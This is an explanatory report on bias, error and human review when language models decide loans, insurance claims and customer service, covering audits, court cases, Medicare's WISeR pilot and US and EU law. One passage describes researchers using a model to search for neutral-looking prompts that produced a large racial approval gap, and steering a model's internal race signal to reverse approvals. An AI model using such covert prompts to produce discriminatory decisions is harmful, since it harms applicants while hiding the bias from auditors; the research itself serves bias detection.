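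The test used only ten personal names per language, and the words "could be" make a model more likely to include doubtful cases. Even so, a lender might ask an applicant whose relatives have Chinese names to explain more deposits than an applicant whose relatives have English names. The extra questions could delay the loan or make the applicant give up. An audit that changed only the applicant's own name would not detect this problem.

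Toles and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in every deposit it flagged and kept only those with the highest rating. This reduced the average gap between English and non-English names from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points.

### The Bank of England staff study

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England staff members, looked inside models that appeared to treat applicants equally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, they first ran a correspondence audit of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, with 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, with only the white applicant approved in 12 and only the Black applicant in 10, which is about what chance would produce.

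Tripathy and Buckmann then examined how Gemma-3-12B processed the files. The model has 48 stages, called layers, and each produces a long list of numbers that represents what the model has read so far. They subtracted the numbers for each white-named file from those for its Black-named twin and averaged the differences over all the pairs. The resulting list is the model's internal signal of race. It grew from layer to layer and then almost disappeared in the last one.

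To test whether this signal could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it and added it back while the model was reading a file, a technique called activation steering. Suppose one of the model's internal numbers averages 3.0 for white-named files and 3.1 for Black-named ones. The difference is 0.1, so with a multiplier of 40 the researchers would add 4.0 to that number while the model reads a white-named file.

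Tripathy and Buckmann tried this on 32 applications with white-sounding names that the model had approved. Adding the signal in certain middle layers, at 40 times the natural difference, turned almost all the approvals into refusals. They conclude that the model retains information about race that can affect its decisions, and that testing only the decisions is not enough.

This may show little about ordinary use, because nobody multiplies the signal when the model assesses a real application. The nearly equal approval rates already include whatever effect the signal has at its natural strength. That strength is about 1% of the size of the full list of numbers, so adding 40 times the signal disturbs the list by roughly 40%. In a further test, a signal taken from a late layer reversed all 32 approvals at only ten times its natural strength, but that signal was naturally much larger.

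A disturbance this large might disrupt a decision whatever it represents, so the researchers repeated the test with differences between names from the same racial group. These reversed far fewer decisions, which supports the researchers' conclusion. However, the same-race differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number disturbed the model less.

The direction of the effect also varied between models. In Gemma-3, steering worked best on approved applicants with white-sounding names, while in Qwen2.5-14B it worked best on approved applicants with Black-sounding names. In Llama-3.1-8B it produced no reliable reversals, because the model stopped giving coherent answers. The results therefore don't show that all models share a hidden bias against one group. All three models are also fairly small, and the steering tests on Gemma-3 used only 100 pairs of applications.

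The study's experiments with instructions are more relevant to lenders. The researchers used another model to search for instructions that would create a racial gap without asking for one. In the worst of four cases, Gemma-3 approved 38% of white-named applicants and 10% of Black-named ones. Because these instructions were selected to create a gap, the result doesn't show how often ordinary ones do. Lenders should still repeat their audits whenever they change the prompt, even if the new wording doesn't mention race.

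Other research finds that models associate names with different things even when their decisions look equal. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to choose between two names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to prefer white, popular, older and less typically male names. Their choices depended heavily on the sentence, and the models were not making decisions about people.

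There is hardly any direct evidence about insurance. Tamkin and colleagues tested a decision on whether to pay an insurance claim, but it was one of 70 scenarios and the model dates from 2023. Tripathy and Buckmann say that insurance underwriting would need its own tests. Insurers also read customers' accounts of what happened, which can reveal a person's background even without a name.

### How customers write

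The closest evidence comes from complaints about financial companies. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told two models to rewrite each of 1,000 real complaints from a US public database in 36 styles without changing any facts. The styles suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, the model used in JevRisk, then decided whether the customer should receive money, another remedy or nothing.

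Customers who wrote in styles associated with older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap in how often customers received money was 0.47 percentage points, between college-educated and high-school styles when GPT-4o-mini made the decisions. That model awarded money in 8.6% of cases overall, so the gap is small but not trivial. Changing the relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style.

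The effect on individual customers could be much larger than these averages suggest. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, GPT-5-mini 6.3%, and Jev about 3%. If 1,000 complaints were each written in two styles, and 21 won money only in the first style and 17 only in the second, the style would change the decision for 38 customers. The average gap would be only 0.4 percentage points because most of the differences would cancel out.

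Some of the rewrites changed facts by mistake. Two other models checked a sample, and one flagged important changes in 3.3% of it and the other in 11.7%. These changes explain little of the inconsistency, because GPT-4o-mini's decisions differed almost as often after Priest removed the flagged versions.

Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social status gap by 87%. However, it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make decisions on individual complaints noticeably more consistent. A company that tries this fix should therefore measure both the gaps and the consistency of decisions again.

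### Dialects and accents in customer service

The differences are larger in live conversations. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked real people to complete retail tasks from τ-bench with an agent that used GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English, and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among older people:

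| Age | Standard American English (%) | African American Vernacular English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 |

The overall difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But different people wrote different messages, so this was not a correspondence audit, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. GPT-4o also dates from 2024.

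In the study, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of tasks with participants aged 18 to 34 in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. All the participants described themselves as at least proficient in English, so the results provide little evidence about customers who struggle with the language.

Most tests of service agents would miss such differences because they use another language model to play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with these simulated customers predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. A company that relies on such tests may overestimate how well its agent serves some customers.

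Harvey (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, reports that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the difference.

Training may be one cause of unequal treatment. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American Language than for mainstream white English. The reward models also often gave lower scores to text in African American Language.

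Accents can matter even more on the phone, depending on the supplier. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI, Google and xAI voice agents from late 2025 and early 2026 on service tasks with simulated callers. Accents reduced the success of xAI's agent by 38% compared with clear American speech, but hardly affected Google's. A company can therefore avoid much of this problem by testing suppliers' agents with its customers' accents.

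### What a passed audit certifies

A lender that passes a well-designed name audit has good evidence that its model, with its current prompt, responds little to the names tested in the kinds of file tested. An audit with more pairs of files can rule out smaller gaps. In the Bank of England staff study, the gap was 0.13 percentage points against Black applicants. If the 1,500 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 points in their favour to 0.75 points against them. The audit therefore could not exclude a gap of 0.75 points, which would mean 750 extra refusals for a lender with 100,000 Black applicants.

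The result does not carry over to a new model, a reworded prompt or a different task, and it doesn't cover signals other than names. A lender can remove names from its files, but *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study in which nine models could still infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés with the identifying details removed. Loan officers' notes and customers' letters, which give lenders and insurers the most reason to use a language model, may contain similar clues.

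A passed audit also does not show that the lender's criteria affect groups equally. To check this, the lender needs to compare approval rates, prices and later defaults across groups of its real applicants, which requires data on their race and sex. US mortgage lenders collect such data for later analysis but are not allowed to use them to make decisions, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025).

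## Does a human reviewer catch the model's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a model's errors, but experiments and insurers' records give little reason to rely on their review. Wrong advice from a computer has made trained doctors less accurate, even when they were free to ignore it. Some insurance staff who officially made the decisions reportedly had about a second per case, and others had a target that left little room to disagree with the software.

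### What a reviewer needs

Companies often respond to concerns about errors, inconsistency and bias by keeping a person in charge of the decision. This is reasonable because an adjuster can phone the claimant or the treating doctor, and may recognise a situation the model wasn't tested on. People and models also tend to make different mistakes, so together they should catch more errors than either would alone.

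That last argument works only if reviewers form their own view of the case. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, makes this less likely.

Reviewers need time to check a model's work properly. An average claim in *InsClaimBench* requires about 23 judgments, so an adjuster who spent 20 seconds on each would need nearly eight minutes. Reviewers also need the original documents, not just the model's summary, and the authority to disagree. In practice, they lack that authority if they have to justify every disagreement in writing but can agree with one click.

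Some errors are hard for a reviewer to see. An adjuster can find a mistake in a payout by redoing the calculation, but an underwriter who reads that an applicant has an 8% chance of default can't tell from the file that the true figure is 16%. Missing facts are also easy to overlook. In the South Korean test of cancer drug reimbursement, models usually assumed that a patient met a requirement when the file didn't mention it, so the recommendation would look complete to a reviewer who didn't check each requirement.

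### How many errors remain after review

Suppose a model recommends decisions on 1,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. The number of wrong final decisions depends on how many of those 200 errors the reviewer catches and how many of the 800 correct recommendations the reviewer overrules.

| What the reviewer does | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overruled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
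| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 200 (20%) |
| Catches half the errors | 100 | 0 | 100 (10%) |
| Catches half the errors, overrules 5% of correct recommendations | 100 | 40 | 140 (14%) |

If a model gets 20% of claims wrong, a reviewer who catches half the errors and makes no new ones still leaves 10% wrong. If another reviewer leaves 14% wrong with the model but would get only 12% wrong working alone, the company would make fewer mistakes without the model.

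With a much better model, review can add more errors than it removes. If the model were wrong in only 20 of the 1,000 claims, the third reviewer would catch 10 of those errors but overrule 49 correct recommendations, leaving 59 wrong decisions instead of 20. A company therefore needs to measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overrule correct recommendations, for example by adding files with known answers to their queue.

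### Experiments with good and bad advice

An experiment with hospital clinicians gives the clearest comparison of decisions made without advice, with good advice and with bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged some cases alone and others with predictions from either a standard AI system or a version deliberately biased, for example, towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

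| Advice | Clinicians' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0 |
| Standard system | 75.9 |
| Standard system with explanations | 77.4 |
| Biased system | 61.7 |
| Biased system with explanations | 63.9 |

Without explanations, the biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, about four times as much as the standard advice raised it. A system that switched between the two would have to give standard advice about 80% of the time for clinicians to do as well on average as they did with no advice (11.3 ÷ (11.3 + 2.9)). The system was an image classifier, not a language model, but the result shows how much bad advice can harm the decisions of people who are qualified to reject it.

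In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o that the doctors could consult or ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

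The average includes three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which did not prevent the problem. The trial was small, and it had no group without advice, so it can't show how much the correct advice helped.

People also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) compared 50 US physicians who diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but often did not use them.

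*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were more accurate than the AI on their own, the combination tended to do better than either. This supports having experts review a weak model in their own field more than it supports having them review a model that already outperforms them.

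There is less evidence about lending. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict outcomes in lending and in pretrial release, with help from a statistical risk score rather than a language model. The participants could not reliably judge the score's accuracy, and did not rely on it more when it performed well. None of these experiments tested professional underwriters or claims adjusters, who may be better at spotting errors because they see similar files every day, or worse because they have far more files to review.

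### When explanations help

The explanations in the hospital experiment did not protect clinicians from bad advice. Clinicians using the biased system were about two percentage points more accurate when they also saw explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A language model's written explanations can make a reviewer more likely to accept its errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to follow the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They were less likely to follow wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

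The difference probably comes from what the reader can check. An explanation such as "the damage resulted from gradual wear, which the policy excludes" mostly repeats the conclusion more persuasively. A link to the engineer's report lets the adjuster check that conclusion, but only if the adjuster has time to open it.

### Cigna's PxDx

The best-known failures of human review in insurance involve Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which are older kinds of software and not language models. Their records show how insurers have organised human review, but they don't measure how accurate language models are.

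Cigna's PxDx software compares the diagnosis on a medical claim with the tests and treatments that the company accepts for that diagnosis. If the claim is for something else, the software prepares a denial for a Cigna doctor to sign. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. At that rate, they would have spent about 100 hours in total on more than 300,000 denials.

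Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. This is a fair point about access to treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

A doctor may be able to confirm that a procedure is missing from a list without reading the patient's file, but a signature given on that basis adds almost nothing to the software's check. The doctor would need to read the file to judge whether the treatment was medically necessary for that patient. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal such denials, so few claims would have been reviewed properly later.

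Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, and Cigna was still defending the case in 2026.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with earlier ones. UnitedHealth acquired the tool when it bought the company naviHealth in 2020. It has used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's traditional health insurance for older people. The families of two members who had died sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override doctors and stop paying for care too early.

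UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said the tool is "used as a guide" to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan (quoted in Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

Whether staff could depart from the guide matters more than its official status. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news organisation STAT reported that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, employees could hardly have met it while following their own judgment. If it applied to the average across patients, they could have given some patients more time only by giving others less.

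The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce evidence on this point. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests. The order covers internal records on whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

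No court has decided whether the denials were wrong. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent a class of members. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

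The lawsuit may never produce an error rate. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for insurance because UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of the claims review it had promised. A member could have overpaid even if the algorithm's predictions were accurate. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs oppose the request as too late.

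### What the 90% error rate measures

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

If about 200 of 100,000 denials were appealed and 180 were reversed, nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800. Judging by the appeals alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unexamined denials were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

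People who appeal may also have stronger cases than those who don't, or relatives and doctors who can help them. A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was a mistake, because the patient may have supplied new evidence. The figure concerns denials by UnitedHealth, so even a correct error rate for denials would not measure how often the algorithm misjudged the length of a stay. The algorithm might have been wrong about many patients whose care UnitedHealth continued to cover.

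More patients appeal in Medicare Advantage as a whole. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* cites figures from the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a patient advocacy group, showing that people appealed about 12% of prior authorisation denials in 2023 and that insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials. Overturned denials therefore made up roughly 10% of all denials (0.12 × 0.80). This figure is more useful than the 80%, but it excludes wrong denials that nobody appealed.

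A better method is to re-examine a sample of denials, whether or not the patient complained. The US health department's inspector general did this in a 2022 report and found that 13% of denied prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a serious problem, but far below the 80% or 90% that appeals seem to suggest. The sample dates from 2019, before insurers used language models widely, so these errors did not come from language models.

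A low appeal rate is also weak evidence that an insurer's denials were correct. Patients appeal fewer than 1% of denials, but many may not know that they can, or may be too ill to do so. The right to appeal protects some patients, but it does not show how well the first reviewer did the job.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The largest current experiment with AI and human review in US health insurance is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started it in January 2026. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation. Under WISeR, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington can either seek it for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have their claims reviewed after treatment and before payment.

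One private company reviews the requests in each state, and CMS encourages all six companies to use AI. Little public information is available about their systems, so it is unclear how much they rely on language models. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that software can approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

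Reviewing only refusals would miss mistaken approvals like those in the South Korean test. It is still a reasonable way to use limited staff time, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain.

Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians do more than confirm refusals. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests received initial approval, and that the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed (22 of every 38). The software may send them every case it cannot approve, so 58% is not necessarily the rate at which they overturned its recommendations. The figures cover one state and a short period, and they do not show whether the remaining 16% of requests were correctly refused.

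Results look worse in Washington state, where Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme. EFF also reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes a March letter in which CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. CMS did not say that the refusals were wrong, but if clinicians reviewed every one, as the rules require, their review did not prevent a pattern that concerned the agency.

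The number of refusals alone does not show that reviewers were rushed. If the two companies issued the refusals over about 60 working days, they refused around 330 requests a day. A clinician who spent ten minutes on each could handle 48 in an eight-hour day, so seven clinicians could have handled the refusals for both companies. Reviewing the requests they approved would have taken additional time. In an October analysis, EFF asked whether the reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

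Many of the documented problems were delays. In February, Genzeon, the New Jersey company, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Some doctors who wanted to contest a refusal reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone for a clinician, according to a June letter published by Rep. Suzan DelBene's office (2026).

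### The effect on patients and the companies' incentives

The first controlled study of WISeR covers its first six months. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared use of the targeted procedures in the six states with trends elsewhere. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other procedures by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but never did did not fall significantly, which suggests the programme caused the decline.

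Steroid injections were down about 21% in the first quarter but only 9% in the second, while the other procedures were down 21% and then 18%. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, as saying that doctors may be adapting quickly. If so, the programme might eventually create a lot of paperwork without changing much about who receives care.

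The study doesn't show whether the patients who missed out needed the procedures. It also can't isolate the effect of AI, because it compares prior authorisation with almost no prior authorisation. Staff working without software might have reduced the use of these procedures by just as much, partly because some doctors may stop requesting procedures that need permission.

The companies that employ the reviewers have a financial reason to refuse requests, since they earn a share of the money Medicare saves. CMS says it counters this with audits and can remove a company that is often wrong. A company also bears the cost of resubmitted requests, and it loses its payment for a refusal if the patient wins an appeal. But EFF found that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. If patients appealed and won as often as they do in Medicare Advantage, the companies would still keep their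 payment for about 90% of refusals.

Congress may end the pilot before better evidence arrives. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, although in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. According to Hanson, the temporary law that funds the government expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill could stop the pilot.

In her letter, DelBene asked CMS how many refusals patients appealed, how many CMS reversed, and what share of refused requests Medicare eventually paid for. These figures would show how often refusals are later corrected. To learn how often the clinicians miss an error, CMS would also have to re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

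## What does the law require of an automated decision?

Neither the United States nor the European Union bans companies from using a language model to decide a loan application or an insurance claim. Their laws impose duties on the company, whatever technology it uses. Depending on the decision, the company may have to give truthful reasons, avoid discrimination, let a person review the outcome, keep records, and test its system. Lending and health insurance have the most specific rules, while claims for damaged cars and homes and most customer service decisions have fewer.

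### Giving reasons for a refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses credit to explain why. Under Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant about the right to receive them.

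CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau's official commentary, requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is specific enough. But it cannot leave out a main reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because it looks odd.

A lender's reasons must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes Regulation B, under which a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failed credit score. The lender also cannot tick the closest reason on a standard form. In an example from the regulation's appendix, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

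A lender with a traditional scorecard can work out the reasons by arithmetic. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the figures are:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 40 | −10 |
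| Time in current job | 15 | 18 | −3 |

The notice would give payment history and existing debts as the main reasons. A language model has no such table of points, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that influenced its decision. The lender can measure each fact's influence with a method such as SHAP, but this takes hundreds of model calls per loan.

The commentary also assumes that either a scoring system or a person made the decision. Regulation B defines a scoring system as one derived statistically from the records of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and classifies everything else as "judgmental". A prompted language model that nobody has fitted to repayment records is probably judgmental. For judgmental systems, the commentary calls for the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but a fully automated refusal involves no such person.

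The category also affects what the model may consider. A statistical scoring system may use age as a predictor, provided it does not count against older applicants. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess something else relevant to creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will last. Datta and Prahallad's prompts included each client's age, and a US lender that copied them would struggle to show that the model used age only in the permitted way.

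Combining a language model with a classifier creates another difficulty. The commentary requires a lender that uses two stages to take its reasons from the stage the applicant failed, or from both if the first was inconclusive. A lender can do this when a scorecard refuses some applicants and an underwriter then reviews the rest. In Datta and Prahallad's hybrid, however, the language model took the random forest's prediction as an input, so an applicant could not fail one stage separately from the other.

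A lender that lacks the information to decide on an application may refuse it as incomplete or ask for what is missing. But if the lender has enough information to decide, it cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason for refusing. An automated system therefore has to determine whether it has enough information, which the models in the South Korean test of drug reimbursement often failed to do.

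### The bureau's withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB once explicitly applied these rules to algorithms. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI could not rely on the bureau's sample checklist when the listed reasons did not fit.

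The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it would not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in its *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the withdrawal notice did not dispute anything in the documents.

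*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a replacement, "Circular 2026-03", with much the same content as the 2022 circular. The replacement is unconfirmed, and Liput may have confused the two circulars. In either case, the act and Regulation B still require lenders to give accurate reasons. The withdrawal makes it less clear how strictly the bureau will enforce this requirement against lenders that use AI.

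### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The rules are stricter for health data, which many insurance claims contain.

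A company cannot always avoid Article 22 by buying a score from someone else and leaving the final step to its own staff. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a bank that refused a customer a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

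The ruling concerned a calculated probability, but its reasoning could also apply to a language model's recommendation. If underwriters follow nearly every refusal a model recommends, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. A lender that relies on human sign-off to stay outside Article 22 would then need evidence that its staff often disagree with the model for good reasons.

The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned what the company has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed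 description of every step would not be.

That kind of explanation suits a language model better than an account of its inner workings, because the company can change the customer's income or debts in the file and run the case again. It should run each version several times, because if the recommendation varies between identical requests, a single comparison could make an irrelevant fact look decisive.

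Companies also cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrecy. If Dun & Bradstreet believed an explanation would reveal a secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. A lender that rents a model from a developer may have little information to hand over.

### Discrimination and the 2026 change to Regulation B

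ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised two ways of breaking this rule. One was disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. The other was disparate impact, and the regulation called the method of proving it the "effects test".

Suppose a lender's model relies heavily on occupation and approves 60% of white applicants but only 45% of Black applicants. Under the effects test, the lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The lender would still lose if another method met that need equally well with less disparity, such as a model that used income records instead of occupation, predicted default equally well and approved 52% of Black applicants.

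The bureau removed this test in a rule that it published on April 22, 2026 and that took effect on July 21. Under the new commentary, quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a neutral criterion violates the act only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The lender in the example would no longer be liable under Regulation B unless it had chosen occupation for that purpose.

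CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the bureau's case mainly on the wording of the act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws whose text refers to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no comparable phrase. The effects test entered Regulation B in 1977 because of congressional committee reports, which the bureau considers too weak to outweigh the text.

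It also gave two practical reasons. To avoid unequal results, lenders might consider race when designing their policies, which would conflict with the act's purpose. They might also avoid new methods whose effects on each group they could not predict. The second concern applies to language models, since a lender often cannot tell in advance how one will treat different groups.

Consumer advocates reply that Congress meant ECOA to cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment law, shortly before Congress wrote ECOA. A 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the act. ECOA also requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. NCLC's *CFPB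 Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) adds that the bureau is rejecting 50 years of consistent interpretation.

The hardest provision for the bureau to explain is another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and, much like ECOA, prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects. The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed disparate impact claims under it in 2015. The bureau answers that the court gave little explanation and relied on an earlier case in which a neighbouring phrase referred to effects, whereas ECOA has no such phrase. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much weight judges give to the text alone.

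The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Some critics argued that disparate impact matters particularly for AI-driven credit models because intent is so hard to prove. A lender that uses a language model may not know which facts the model relied on, and nobody chose how much weight to give them, so an applicant would have trouble showing that anyone intended the result.

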